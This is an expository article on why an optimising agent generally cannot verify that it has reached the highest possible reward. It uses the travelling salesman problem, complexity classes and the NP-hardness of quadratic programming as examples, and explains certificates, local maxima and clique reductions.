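# Why an agent cannot in general verify that it has reached the highest possible reward

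## What would an agent need in order to know that it has the highest possible reward?

In many problems, an agent chooses from a set of allowed options, each of which earns a number called the *reward*, and tries to make that number as large as possible. The reward might be the miles a route saves for a delivery firm, or the points on the screen for a game-playing program. The agent can see how much reward it has earned, but it usually cannot tell whether another choice would have earned more. For large classes of problems, nobody knows a method that settles this question in a reasonable time. The reasons come from computational complexity theory, which studies how much work a problem requires, and reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn from reward by trial and error.

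In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, acts and receives a reward. Its *return* is the total reward over time, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions, given what it observes. The agent therefore has to get a whole policy right, but verifying that it has chosen correctly is difficult even for a single choice.

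Let the agent pick any number $x$, and let the reward be

$$f(x) = -3x^4 + 4x^3 + 12x^2.$$

The graph has two peaks, one of height 5 at $x = -1$ and one of height 32 at $x = 2$, with a dip to 0 between them. If an agent at $x = -1$ moves to $-1.1$ or $-0.9$, its reward drops to about 4.8. It has reached a *local maximum*, a choice that no small change improves. The *global maximum*, the highest value that any allowed choice can attain, is 32. The agent cannot tell from the rewards near $x = -1$ that a taller peak exists, because another function could have exactly the same curve there and no second peak.

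### Two claims in one

The statement "32 is the highest possible reward" joins two claims. One is that some choice earns 32, and a single example proves it: put $x = 2$ into the formula and compute. The other is that no choice earns more than 32. That concerns every number on the line, and no pile of examples proves it. In this case a little algebra does:

$$32 - f(x) = (x-2)^2\,(3x^2 + 8x + 8).$$

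The square is never negative, and the remaining factor equals $3(x + \tfrac{4}{3})^2 + \tfrac{8}{3}$, which is always positive. So $f(x)$ never exceeds 32. The factorisation may take some thought to find, but it can be checked in a minute by multiplying out the brackets.

An *upper bound* is a number proved to be at least as large as the global maximum. Here 32 and 1,000 are both upper bounds, though 1,000 is not very useful. The *optimality gap* is the global maximum minus the value obtained so far, which is 27 for the agent at $x = -1$. An agent rarely knows its gap, but if it knows an upper bound $U$ and has earned $R$, the gap is at most $U - R$. A *certificate* is evidence, quick to check, that the gap is zero or below a stated size. The factorisation is one example. A *test of achievement* is a procedure the agent itself can use to tell that nothing better is attainable.

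A well-documented case shows how far apart the two claims can lie. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a list of places, or, put as maximisation, for the tour with the highest reward when the reward is minus the length. In March 2003 the computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found a tour through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. As Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts, the proof that no shorter tour exists took another fourteen months. The computation log, the University of Waterloo's *SW24978*, has entries from 2001 on. With the signs changed to fit maximisation, these are some of the stages:

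| Date | Best reward found | Upper bound | Gap at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2001 | −855,683 | −855,331 | 352 |
| 4 September 2001 | −855,618 | −855,331 | 287 |
| June 2003 | −855,597 | −855,528 | 69 |
| 20 May 2004 | −855,597 | −855,597 | 0 |

The tour stayed the same between the last two rows, and all the work went into the upper bound. The whole project used the equivalent of 84.8 years on one processor of the time. The researchers bounded every tour at once by looking for the best value over a wider set of candidates, which includes every tour and is much easier to search. No tour can beat the best member of that set. Their first run of this method proved that no tour could be more than 0.0241% shorter than Helsgaun's, according to the University of Waterloo.

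The best known result does not establish an upper bound on reward. *SpecEvo* (2026), a paper on scientific discovery with language models, uses a benchmark of 36 optimisation problems that scores each solution against a reference value, often the best solution on record. Scores above 1 can occur because a new solution sometimes beats that record, so an agent that scores 1 cannot conclude that it has reached the highest possible score.

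### Goal tests and open-ended rewards

In some tasks, the definition of the reward includes an upper bound, so the agent does not have to search for one and can recognise the highest possible reward when it receives it. For example, a maze may give a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else, and a programming task may score a program by how many of 40 tests it passes.

Zero training error works the same way. Suppose a network learns from 50,000 labelled pictures, and the reward is minus the number that it labels wrongly. The number of mistakes cannot be negative, so we know before training begins that the reward cannot exceed 0. If the trained network labels every picture correctly, its weights are a certificate of global optimality, because anyone can run the network on the pictures and count the mistakes, however hard the weights were to find. The certificate covers only this reward.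 The network may still do badly on new pictures, just as a program that passes its 40 tests may contain a bug that those tests don't catch.

Once a single mistake remains, however, the agent can't tell from its score of −1 whether it has reached the maximum. If the training set contains the same picture twice under different labels, every network gets one of the two wrong, so −1 is the maximum. Otherwise, the search may have missed a better network. There may also be no maximum. Under the logarithmic loss common in training classifiers, the error shrinks towards zero as the probabilities predicted for the correct labels approach 1, but never reaches it with finite weights.

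Achille and Soatto (2025) state the general rule in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*. If an agent knows the maximum reward, and knows that some choice attains it, it can replace the original reward with a yes-or-no test of whether a choice earns the maximum. It can then try the candidates one by one and stop when one passes. This search is sure to succeed, although the time it takes may grow exponentially with the length of the solution. The agent needs both pieces of knowledge, because if it knew only an upper limit that no choice reaches, it would keep searching for as long as candidates remained.

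Achille and Soatto add that the agent generally does not know the maximum achievable reward. They point out that whether a reward can be improved is in general undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers the question correctly in every case. They propose that the agent decide when to stop by weighing the expected gain from further search against its cost, a rule taken from the Pandora's box problem in the economics of search.

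In open-ended tasks, such as shortening a delivery route or speeding up code, an agent does not know the highest achievable reward. Zero is a valid lower bound on running time, but no program can reach it, so it doesn't help an engineer decide when to stop. Designers of AI benchmarks have recently sought out such tasks. *ALE-Bench* (2025) uses programming contests on delivery routing, crew scheduling and power-grid balancing, where true optima are out of reach and scores can keep rising. *FrontierCS* (2025) has 156 problems with the same property. In one, the solver packs irregular tiles as densely as it can. Human experts and language models both produce valid packings, but these differ a good deal in density and fall short of the optimum.

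*InnoGym* (2025), another benchmark, scores a solution by multiplying a legality factor, which is 1 if the solution follows the rules and 0 if it doesn't, by a number for how good the solution is. An agent with access to the rules can determine the legality factor, but according to the paper, the optimum for quality is often unknown or intractable, and may not exist.

### Why one perfect episode is not enough

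Chance weakens even a goal test. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, define the objective of reinforcement learning as an expected value, an average over all the histories of observations and actions that a policy and its environment can produce together. With a constant discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and rewards $r_1, r_2, r_3$ and so on, the expected return of a policy $\pi$ is

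$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\right].$$

Expected return is an average over possible histories, and an episode, one run from start to finish, shows only one of them. Suppose a card game pays 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A policy that wins 60% of its games will often score 1, the most a game allows, but its expected return is 0.6, and another policy may reach 0.9. Ten straight wins would be strong evidence against a 60% win rate, since a policy with that rate wins ten in a row only about 6 times in 1,000. But a policy that wins 90% of its games does so about one time in three, and a 95% policy may still exist.

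An average score of 1 may also be unattainable. If the cards dealt make one game in twenty unwinnable for any player, the best expected return is 0.95, and even the best policy will keep losing some games. A single episode with the highest possible score proves that a policy is optimal only if the policy and the environment are both deterministic and every episode starts from the same position.

### Too much work, or too little information

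An agent can fail to establish an upper bound for either of two reasons, and the remedies differ.

Sometimes the agent has the full description of the reward, but finding the maximum takes too much computation. A route planner with a complete map can work out the length of any tour. With 20 stops there are about $6 \times 10^{16}$ round trips, so a computer that checks a billion a second needs nearly two years, and one more stop multiplies the count by 20. Similarly, Achille and Soatto observe that in chess a search through all possible moves would eventually find the best one without any training; training reduces the time needed to find it.

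In other cases the reward is a *black box*, which means the agent can evaluate it at points it chooses but does not have the formula. Suppose the agent can only try values of $x$ in the two-peak example. Even after a thousand trials, there are functions that match every result but rise to 1,000 between two of the tested points. The agent needs more samples or a guarantee about the function's shape, rather than a faster computer. Many real agents have both problems, because they must learn the reward and cannot finish the search.

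### P, NP and NP-hard

Complexity theory makes "too much work" precise. It deals mainly in yes-or-no questions, so a maximisation problem has to be turned into a series of questions of the form "does any choice earn at least $t$?" *Alleviating the quantum Big-M problem* (2023), a paper on optimisation with quantum computers, notes that fast answers to such threshold questions yield the optimal value by binary search, which halves the remaining range each time. For whole-number rewards between 0 and a million, 20 questions are enough. The two claims correspond to two of these questions, since the maximum is 700 if the answer is yes for $t = 700$ and no for $t = 701$.

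The class *P* contains the questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time, which means that its worst-case running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The class *NP* contains the questions whose yes answers have short certificates that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. No answers need no certificate. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) compares NP questions to jigsaws and Sudoku, which are easy to check once solved. Every problem in P is also in NP, but no one knows whether the two classes are the same. This open question is called P versus NP.

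In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of someone at Meta who wants 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. In a graph, a set of points in which every two are joined is called a *clique*. Checking a proposed list of 300 names means looking up 44,850 pairs. Nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying all groups of 300.

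A *reduction* is a fast translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. For example, suppose we want to find 300 users, no two of whom are friends. If we swap friends and strangers throughout the graph, the problem becomes finding a clique of 300 users, so any fast method for finding cliques would solve it too. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it. Finding the largest clique and finding the shortest tour are both NP-hard, so a fast method for either would give us a fast method for every problem in NP.

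A problem can be difficult in practice without being known to be NP-hard. Primality testing had no proven fast method until three computer scientists in Kanpur found one in 2002, yet nobody had shown it to be NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would prove that P = NP, which most researchers doubt but nobody has ruled out. Any claim that an NP-hard problem has no fast method therefore assumes that P differs from NP.

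Results announced in late 2026 do not refute that assumption. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic claimed algorithms that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how quickly running time grows in the worst cases. An independent examination was under way in November, and Eurasia Review points out that such an algorithm can still be slower than any polynomial one. In November, both companies released proofs that VP differs from VNP, a statement about algebraic formulas. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers have long treated this statement as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, but proving it does not settle whether P ≠ NP. Fortnow wrote in December that he believes P ≠ NP and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

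NP-hardness also concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no method is fast on every instance of an NP-hard problem, but a given instance may still be solved. The Swedish tour was, and the University of Waterloo's *Optimal Tour of Sweden* lists a later record of 85,900 cities, from a problem in chip design. Fortnow acknowledges that existing solvers could work well on the problems people care about even if P ≠ NP. An agent that knows its type of problem is NP-hard still does not know whether its own instance is difficult.

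## Why is it NP-hard to maximise even a quadratic function?

It may not be surprising that the best clique or delivery tour is hard to find, since the agent must choose among separate combinations. But a smooth reward can also be hard to maximise, even though the agent can tell in which direction it rises. If the reward and the constraints are all linear, known methods find the maximum in polynomial time. The next simplest rewards are quadratic, which also contain squares and products of two variables. Those extra terms are enough to make maximisation NP-hard.

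A *quadratic program* asks for the maximum of

$$f(x) = x^\top Q x + c^\top x$$

over all lists of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ that satisfy some linear constraints, such as $x_1 + x_2 \le 10$ or $x_3 \ge 0$. The symmetric matrix $Q$ holds the coefficients of the squares and products, and $c$ those of the linear terms. The constraints cut out a region with flat sides, called a *polytope* if it is bounded.

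A suitable rotation of the axes removes the products and turns the quadratic part into $\lambda_1 u_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_n u_n^2$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the *eigenvalues* of $Q$. The reward curves downwards along an axis with a negative eigenvalue and upwards along one with a positive eigenvalue. If no eigenvalue is positive, the function is *concave*. Much of the literature minimises instead, which reverses the signs, so a "negative eigenvalue" in a paper's title often means a positive one here.

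### Why concave rewards are easy

Suppose an agent is at $x$ and some other allowed choice $y$ earns more. The line segment from $x$ to $y$ stays inside the allowed region because the constraints are linear. A concave function never dips below the straight line between two points on its graph, so a fraction $t$ of the way from $x$ to $y$, the agent earns at least $(1-t)f(x) + t f(y)$. This is more than $f(x)$ for every $t$ above zero, however small, so there are better choices arbitrarily close to $x$, and $x$ is not a local maximum.

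Every local maximum of a concave reward is global, so if the agent can establish that no small change increases the reward, it can verify that it has reached the highest possible reward. Pardalos and Vavasis (1991), in *Quadratic programming with one negative eigenvalue is NP-hard*, credit Kozlov, Tarasov and Khachiyan with showing in 1979 that the ellipsoid algorithm solves the concave quadratic case in polynomial time.

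The argument fails when the function curves upward. Let the reward be $x^2$ for $x$ between −1 and 2. At −1 the agent earns 1 and every small allowed change lowers its reward, but at 2 it would earn 4. If the reward is the sum of the squares of 100 such variables, it has $2^{100}$ local maxima, about $10^{30}$. That problem is still trivial, because the agent can set each variable to 2 without regard to the others. For the problem to be hard, the variables also have to interact, and a graph is a convenient way to define those interactions.

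### The Motzkin–Straus theorem

Take a graph with $n$ points. Its *adjacency matrix* $A$ has a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if points $i$ and $j$ are joined, and a 0 otherwise. The agent spreads a total weight of 1 over the points, with no negative weights, and earns

$$x^\top A x = 2 \sum_{\text{joined pairs } i,j} x_i x_j.$$

If we draw two points independently, using the weights as probabilities, this is the chance that they are joined. (The same quadratic can therefore arise in a decision process, with the weights as action probabilities.) In 1965 Motzkin and Straus proved that the maximum is exactly

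$$1 - \frac{1}{w},$$

where $w$ is the number of points in the largest clique. The proof needs only school algebra.

Putting weight $1/w$ on each member of a largest clique achieves this value. The clique has $w(w-1)$ ordered pairs of different members, and each contributes $1/w^2$, for a total of $1 - 1/w$.

To show that no weighting earns more, we can shift the weight in any weighting onto a clique without lowering the reward. If two points both carry weight but are not joined, the reward has no term in the product of their weights, so it changes at a constant rate as weight moves from one to the other and the other weights stay fixed. In at least one direction the reward does not fall, and the agent can move weight that way until one of the two points has none. Each round leaves one fewer point with weight, so the process ends with all the weight on a clique.

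Suppose this clique has $k$ points. The total weight is 1, so its square is also 1, and expanding that square gives all the products plus all the squares. The reward contains all the products but none of the squares, so it equals $1 - (x_1^2 + \dots + x_k^2)$. The sum of squares is smallest when the weights are equal, where it is $1/k$. The final reward is therefore at most $1 - 1/k$, which is at most $1 - 1/w$. No move lowered the reward, so the original weighting also earned at most $1 - 1/w$. *Finite convergence of sum-of-squares hierarchies for the stability number of a graph* (Laurent and Vargas, 2021) uses the same weight-shifting moves for the mirror-image problem of finding a large set of points with no two joined.

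The theorem lets us find cliques by solving quadratic programs. To find out whether Facebook has 300 users who are all friends with one another, we can write down the adjacency matrix and check whether any weighting gives a value of at least 299/300. If the largest clique has only 299 members, the maximum is 298/299, which is 1/89,700 lower. Computing the maximum to six decimal places would be enough to tell the two apart. A fast method for quadratic programs would therefore give a fast method for cliques, so quadratic programming is NP-hard too.

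*On generalized KKT points for the Motzkin-Straus program* (2023) describes "spurious" solutions, which are weightings that earn the maximum reward although the points they use do not form a clique. For example, in a row of three points with the middle one joined to both ends, putting weight 1/2 on the middle and 1/4 on each end earns the maximum of 1/2, although the ends are not joined. Moving all the end weight to one end recovers a clique of two. Adding a suitable term to the reward also eliminates spurious solutions.

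### Stuck at one half: a five-point example

Let points 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, and let points 4 and 5 be joined only to each other. The reward is

$$f(x) = 2(x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3 + x_4x_5).$$

Putting weight 1/2 on each of points 4 and 5 gives a reward of 1/2. Putting weight 1/3 on each of points 1, 2 and 3 gives 2/3, which is the global maximum because the largest clique has three points.

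Consider an agent at the first of these weightings. If it shifts weight between 4 and 5, its reward falls, since $2x_4x_5$ is largest when the two weights are equal. If it moves a share $s$ of the total weight to the triangle, then however it divides that share, its reward is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-s)^2 + \tfrac{2}{3}s^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} - s + \tfrac{7}{6}s^2.$$

Moving 1% of the weight lowers the reward to at most about 0.490. The bound falls to 2/7 when $s$ is 3/7 and returns to 1/2 only when $s$ reaches 6/7. The agent is therefore at a strict local maximum, where every small change lowers the reward, and it would have to move more than 85% of its weight to see any improvement.

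The agent sees a reward of 1/2 and finds that every small change lowers it. If the graph had no triangle, 1/2 would be the global maximum, and every small change would still lower the reward, though the amounts could differ slightly. Laurent and Vargas give an exact test for strict local maxima. Equal weights on a clique pass if every point outside the clique is missing links to at least two of its members. An agent can run this test quickly even on a large graph. Here the weightings on 4 and 5 and on the triangle both pass, so the test can't distinguish the global maximum from one that is only local.

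The agent could learn the whole graph by experiment. If it puts half its weight on each of two points, it earns 1/2 if they are joined and 0 if they are not, so ten trials are enough to find every link among five points. It can then find the triangle by checking the ten possible triples. In a graph of 1,000 points, finding every link takes 499,500 trials, which is feasible for a computer. But checking every group of 20 points for a clique would mean checking about $3 \times 10^{41}$ groups. The agent has complete information by then, and the remaining obstacle is the amount of computation.

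### From Sahni to a single positive eigenvalue

Sartaj Sahni had proved in 1974 that quadratic programming is NP-hard when the reward curves upwards in every direction. Del Pia (2026), in *Two-Stage Mixed-Integer Quadratic Programming in Polynomial Time*, writes out essentially his reduction, which starts from the subset sum problem: given some whole numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and a target $b$, do some of the numbers add up to exactly $b$? The agent picks $y_1, \dots, y_n$ between 0 and 1 with $a_1y_1 + \dots + a_ny_n = b$, and its reward is

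$$\sum_j (y_j^2 - y_j).$$

Each term is zero if $y_j$ is 0 or 1 and negative in between. So the maximum is 0 if some subset sums to the target, and below 0 otherwise. With the numbers 3, 5 and 9 and the target 12, the agent can take all of 3 and 9 and earn 0. If the target is 11, no subset sums to it, and the agent does best by taking all of 3 and eight ninths of 9, which earns −8/81, or about −0.1.

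The problem is NP-hard even though the agent knows in advance that its reward cannot exceed 0. An agent that earns 0 knows it has finished, as it would if it reached zero training error, but one that earns −0.1 does not know whether a higher reward is possible.

Quadratic programming is also in NP, as Stephen Vavasis showed in 1990. The natural certificate for "some choice earns at least $t$" is the choice itself, but the variables can be any real numbers, and a number like $\sqrt{2}$ cannot be written out in full as a decimal. At a best choice, some constraints hold with equality, and the slope of the reward must be zero along the side of the region that they define. For a quadratic reward, these conditions are linear equations, and if a maximum exists, they lead to a best choice whose coordinates are fractions of moderate length. Yes answers therefore have short certificates, as membership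 in NP requires. In *The Complexity of Approximating a Nonlinear Program*, Bellare and Rogaway (1993) present the results of Sahni and Vavasis together and add that even approximating the maximum well is hard.

By 1990, quadratic programs were known to be easy when they have no positive eigenvalues and hard when all their eigenvalues are positive. Pardalos and Vavasis showed that a single positive eigenvalue is enough to make them NP-hard.

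Their construction also starts from a clique question: does a graph with $n$ points contain a clique of size $k$? For each point the agent chooses a number $\xi_j$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the point is in the group. The numbers must add up to $k$, and two points that are not joined may not have numbers adding up to more than 1. In the version that Del Pia gives, the agent's choices determine two further quantities,

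$$x = \sum_j 4^j \xi_j, \qquad z = \sum_j 4^{2j} \xi_j + 2\sum_{i<j} 4^{i+j}\, \eta_{ij},$$

where each $\eta_{ij}$ must be at least 0 and at least $\xi_i + \xi_j - 1$. The reward is $x^2 - z$.

If every $\xi_j$ is 0 or 1, the agent can set $\eta_{ij}$ equal to the product $\xi_i\xi_j$. Then $z$ equals the expansion of $x^2$, and the reward is 0. Pardalos and Vavasis proved that no choice earns more than 0, and that the agent can reach 0 only if the graph has a clique of size $k$. In the five-point graph with $k = 3$, choosing the triangle gives $x = 4 + 16 + 64 = 84$, and both $x^2$ and $z$ equal 7,056. A graph of four points with no links has no clique of size 2. With $k = 2$, the constraints force the agent to set every $\xi_j$ to 1/2, and the best reward is −6,052.

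The powers of 4 stop the agent from gaining by taking fractions of points. If all the coefficients were 1 instead, the agent could take half of each of three points to get $x^2 = 2.25$ and $z = 1.5$, and the reward would be above 0 without any clique.

The reward is linear except for one term, the square of $x$. If the agent knew the right value of $x$, it would only have to solve an ordinary linear program, so all the difficulty lies in choosing that one number. Without the constraints that describe the graph and the size $k$, each of the $2^n$ ways to choose whole points gives a different value of $x$ and a peak reward of 0. Between any two of these peaks there are values of $x$ at which even the best reward is negative. Those constraints remove every peak that does not correspond to a clique of size $k$, and the agent has to find out whether any peaks are left.

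### Local maxima can be hard to find too

An agent that can't find the global maximum might settle for a local one. In 1992 Pardalos and Vavasis listed the complexity of finding a local optimum among seven open problems in numerical optimisation. Earlier work had shown that it is NP-hard to check whether a given point is a local optimum, but an agent might still have been able to find another point that was easy to recognise as one. Ahmadi and Zhang (2020) showed in *On the Complexity of Finding a Local Minimizer of a Quadratic Function* that no polynomial-time algorithm can find a local optimum of every quadratic function over a polytope unless P = NP.

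Their proof uses sets of points with no two joined, but it carries over to cliques. To ask whether a graph has a clique of size $r$, set $k = r - \tfrac12$. The agent again puts non-negative weights on the points, but the total may now be anything from 0 up to a limit $N$. Its reward is

$$q(x) = k\, x^\top A x - (k-1)(x_1 + \dots + x_n)^2.$$

By the Motzkin–Straus theorem, the best reward for a total weight of $s$ is $s^2(1 - k/w)$. For the five-point graph, this is $s^2/6$ if we ask about a clique of three and $-s^2/6$ if we ask about a clique of four.

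If there is no clique of size $r$, every weighting except zero has a negative reward, so the agent can always improve by shrinking all its weights a little, and zero is the only local maximum. If there is such a clique, zero is not a local maximum, because even tiny weights on the clique give a positive reward. A weighting with a negative reward improves if the agent scales it down, and one with a positive reward improves if the agent scales it up, as long as its total weight is below the limit $N$. Ahmadi and Zhang use the half in $k$ to rule out a non-zero local maximum with reward 0 and total weight below $N$. Every local maximum therefore has total weight $N$. An algorithm that returned any local maximum would answer the clique question, because we could check whether its total weight was 0 or $N$.

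Ahmadi and Zhang show, by making $N$ large enough, that no polynomial-time algorithm can always even get within a distance $c^n$ of a local optimum, for any constant $c$, unless P = NP. The region grows along with this distance, so a corollary with moderate numbers is more informative. When the coefficients are whole numbers no larger than $2n$ in size, a polynomial-time algorithm still cannot guarantee a distance of $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$ for any constant $\epsilon$ below 1, unless P = NP. The two possible locations in that version are at least $2\sqrt{n}$ apart.

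In this construction, zero weight is always a stationary point, where the slope gives the agent no direction in which to improve. The proof therefore does not show that stationary points are hard to find. But zero weight may not be a local maximum, and an agent that only follows the slope may stop there without determining whether it is one.

Some NP-hard quadratic programs have local maxima that are easy to find. A result by Laurent and Vargas implies that the Motzkin–Straus program is one of them. Suppose the agent starts with a clique that no single point can extend and gives its members equal weight. This is a local maximum unless two joined points outside the clique are each linked to every member except the same one. In that case the agent can replace that member with the two points, which makes the clique larger by one. The clique can grow at most $n$ times, so the agent soon reaches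 a local maximum, though perhaps one as poor as the pair in the five-point graph. Ahmadi and Zhang mention another exception, the concave knapsack problem. Solving it globally is NP-hard, but Moré and Vavasis found a polynomial-time method for finding local optima.

### Where the border between easy and hard runs

A problem with positive eigenvalues can still be easy, because difficulty also depends on the shape of the allowed region. Suppose the reward is $x^\top Q x$ and the only constraint is that $x$ lies in a ball of radius 1 centred at the origin. With eigenvalues 3, 1 and −2, the reward in rotated coordinates is $3u_1^2 + u_2^2 - 2u_3^2$. This is at most $3(u_1^2 + u_2^2 + u_3^2)$, which is at most 3. The agent earns 3 by moving one unit from the origin along the first axis. In general, the maximum over this ball is the largest eigenvalue, or 0 if none is positive. Standard linear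 algebra methods compute it quickly to any desired accuracy.

The trap in the five-point graph also disappears if the weights can range over a ball instead of having to add up to 1, because a ball has no corners or flat sides where the agent could get stuck. The maximum is now 2, with equal values on the triangle. Equal values on points 4 and 5 give a reward of 1, but turning by any small angle towards the triangle raises it.

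In a box, where the only constraint is that each variable lies between 0 and 1, some cases are hard and others are easy. *Treewidth and the complexity of box-constrained quadratic programs* (Del Pia and Khajavirad, 2026) lists several easy ones. If the number of variables is fixed, an algorithm can go through every combination of each variable being at 0, at 1 or in between. For $n$ variables there are $3^n$ combinations, which is 59,049 for ten variables but far too many to check for a hundred. The problem is also easy if the number of non-zero eigenvalues is fixed. The construction by Pardalos and Vavasis has only one non-zero eigenvalue, but it depends on constraints that tie the variables together, which a box does not have.

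Del Pia and Khajavirad's own results concern which variables interact. These interactions form a graph, with a point for each variable and a line between any two whose product appears in the reward. If the graph has no closed loops, an algorithm can work inwards from the ends. For each end variable, it calculates the best reward as a function of the neighbouring variable, then repeats this for the neighbour. The number of arithmetic steps grows only as $n^2$. But the problem becomes NP-hard for graphs of *treewidth* two, even when no entry of $Q$ or $c$ exceeds 5 in size. Treewidth is a common measure of how far a graph is from having no loops, and two is the next level up from loop-free graphs.

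By contrast, the problem is easy for any fixed treewidth if the variables can only be 0 or 1. Allowing fractions makes it harder, which the two researchers find surprising. A variable may need a fractional value only if its square has a negative coefficient; otherwise, some best choice sets it to 0 or 1. The hard cases must therefore have some of the downward curvature that makes a fully concave reward easy to maximise.

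The number of positive eigenvalues is not a reliable measure of difficulty either. A problem with just one can be NP-hard, but Del Pia describes a class of problems that can be solved in polynomial time however many they have. In these problems, many small groups of variables affect each other only through a few central variables. An energy company might, for example, set the capacity of two plants and then plan separately for each of a thousand weather scenarios. Once the central variables are set, the agent can solve each group on its own. Del Pia shows that the possible values of the central variables fall into a manageable number of regions, and that within each region the problem reduces to a small quadratic program. This method runs in polynomial time as long as the number of central variables and the size of the groups stay fixed.

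An agent that has the formula can often tell whether the function is easy to maximise. It can check for concavity by computing the eigenvalues and for loops by tracing the graph. It can also find Del Pia's structure by trying every small set of variables as the central ones and checking whether the rest split into small groups.

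## Is checking a claimed maximum easier than finding one?

Suppose someone gives the agent a choice and claims that no better one exists, so the agent only has to check the claim. A single better choice would refute it, but confirming it requires ruling out every alternative, as the researchers did for the Swedish tour.

The class *coNP* contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "no" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. "Is this tour the shortest?" belongs to coNP because a shorter tour proves that the answer is no. "Is this graph free of cliques of 300 points?" belongs for the same reason, with such a clique as the proof. Every question in P belongs to both NP and coNP, since an algorithm can answer it in polynomial time without a certificate.

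In a finite problem, an agent could prove that its reward is the maximum by listing the reward of every alternative, but such a list is usually far too long to count as a certificate.

### Short certificates would make NP equal to coNP

Suppose that every graph had a short certificate of the size of its largest clique. We could then prove that a graph has no clique of 300 points by presenting the certificate that its largest clique has, say, 274. So "no" answers to the clique question would have short certificates, as "yes" answers already do. Every question in NP reduces to the clique question, and a reduction preserves the answer, so "no" answers to every question in NP would have short certificates too. NP would therefore be contained in coNP. Swapping "yes" and "no" in the argument gives the reverse containment, so the two classes would be equal.

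The same argument works for any other NP-hard maximisation problem. Most researchers believe that NP and coNP differ, but nobody has proved it. This assumption is at least as strong as P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, all three classes would be the same. NP and coNP may also be equal to each other but different from P. Every maximum clique would then have a short certificate that no larger clique exists, but an agent might have no fast way to find that certificate.

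Without a certificate, the agent needs a fast test of its own. For cliques, such a test would also solve the original problem. If an agent could quickly check the claim "the largest clique has exactly $t$ points", it could try $t = 1, 2, 3$ and so on until the test succeeded. In a graph of 1,000 points, this would take at most 1,000 tests.

For some other problems, checking seems easier than finding. Suppose an agent picks a prime number that divides 8,633 and earns that number as its reward. The equation $89 \times 97 = 8{,}633$ proves that 97 is the maximum, because both factors are prime and a number has only one prime factorisation. Such a proof can be checked quickly even for large numbers, because the AKS test determines whether a number is prime in polynomial time. There is no known polynomial-time method for finding the factors on an ordinary computer. If this problem were NP-hard,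 its short certificates would make NP equal to coNP, so few researchers expect it to be NP-hard.

### Recognising a tour that is not the shortest

An agent may want to check whether a tour it has is the shortest without solving the whole problem. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz (1977) proved in *On the Complexity of Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem* that deciding whether a given tour is suboptimal is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP.

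Papadimitriou and Steiglitz's proof starts from a graph and a path that visits every point once, but whose two ends are not joined. They showed that, even given this path, deciding whether the graph also contains a closed circuit through all the points is NP-complete. They then turned the points into cities, with a distance of 1 between joined points and 2 between all others. With $n$ cities, following the path and returning to the start gives a tour of length $n + 1$, since only the last link has length 2. A shorter tour must have length $n$ and use only links of length 1, so it is a closed circuit in the original graph.

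For example, take five cities linked in the order 1–2–3–4–5, with extra links 1–3 and 2–5. The tour that follows this order and returns from 5 to 1 has length 6. It is not the shortest, because the tour 1–3–4–5–2–1 has length 5. If we remove the link 2–5, city 5 has only one link left, so no circuit made only of links can pass through it, and 6 becomes the shortest possible length.

In these problems the agent knows that its optimality gap is either 0 or 1, but finding out which is NP-hard. Checking whether a single link belongs to some shortest tour is no easier, because the link that closes the path belongs to one exactly when the graph has no circuit. By making the long links even longer, Papadimitriou and Steiglitz showed that it is also NP-complete to recognise a tour more than twice as long as the shortest one, although the distances then no longer satisfy the triangle inequality.

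Their result limits local search, a common method that starts with any tour and keeps replacing it with a better one from a set of similar tours. To stop only at a shortest tour, the method must in each round either find a better tour or establish that none exists anywhere. Unless P = NP, no method can always do this in polynomial time. In *Some Examples of Difficult Traveling Salesman Problems*, the same two researchers construct cases in which local search does badly. One has 80 cities and a single best tour of length 80. It also has 185,794,560 next-best tours, which can be made as long as we like, and an agent cannot improve any of them by changing fewer than 30 links.

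### Checking a local maximum

To confirm a local maximum, an agent only has to rule out better choices nearby. Even this can be NP-hard when the reward is quadratic and the constraints are linear. Murty and Kabadi (1987) proved this in *Some NP-complete problems in quadratic and nonlinear programming* by a reduction from subset sum. According to Ahmadi and Zhang, Pardalos and Schnitger obtained the same result in 1988. *ORF 523 Lecture 14*, a set of lecture notes by Ahmadi and Hall (2017), gives a shorter proof using cliques.

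Let $A$ be the adjacency matrix of a graph, $J$ the matrix whose entries are all 1, and $t$ a positive whole number. The agent chooses non-negative numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, with no limit on their total, and earns

$$g(x) = -x^\top\big(t(J - A) - J\big)x = t\,x^\top A x - (t-1)(x_1 + \dots + x_n)^2.$$

The second form follows because $x^\top J x$ is the square of the total. At the origin, where every variable is 0, the reward is 0. Is the origin a local maximum?

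The formula is the same as in Ahmadi and Zhang's construction, but with $t$ in place of $k$ and no limit on the total. The best reward for a total of $s$ is therefore $s^2(1 - t/w)$, where $w$ is the size of the largest clique.

If $w$ is at most $t$, the reward is never positive, so the origin is both a local and a global maximum. If $w$ is larger than $t$, the agent can earn a positive reward with an arbitrarily small total, so the origin is not a local maximum. A fast test for whether the origin is a local maximum would therefore also be a fast test for whether the graph has a clique larger than $t$.

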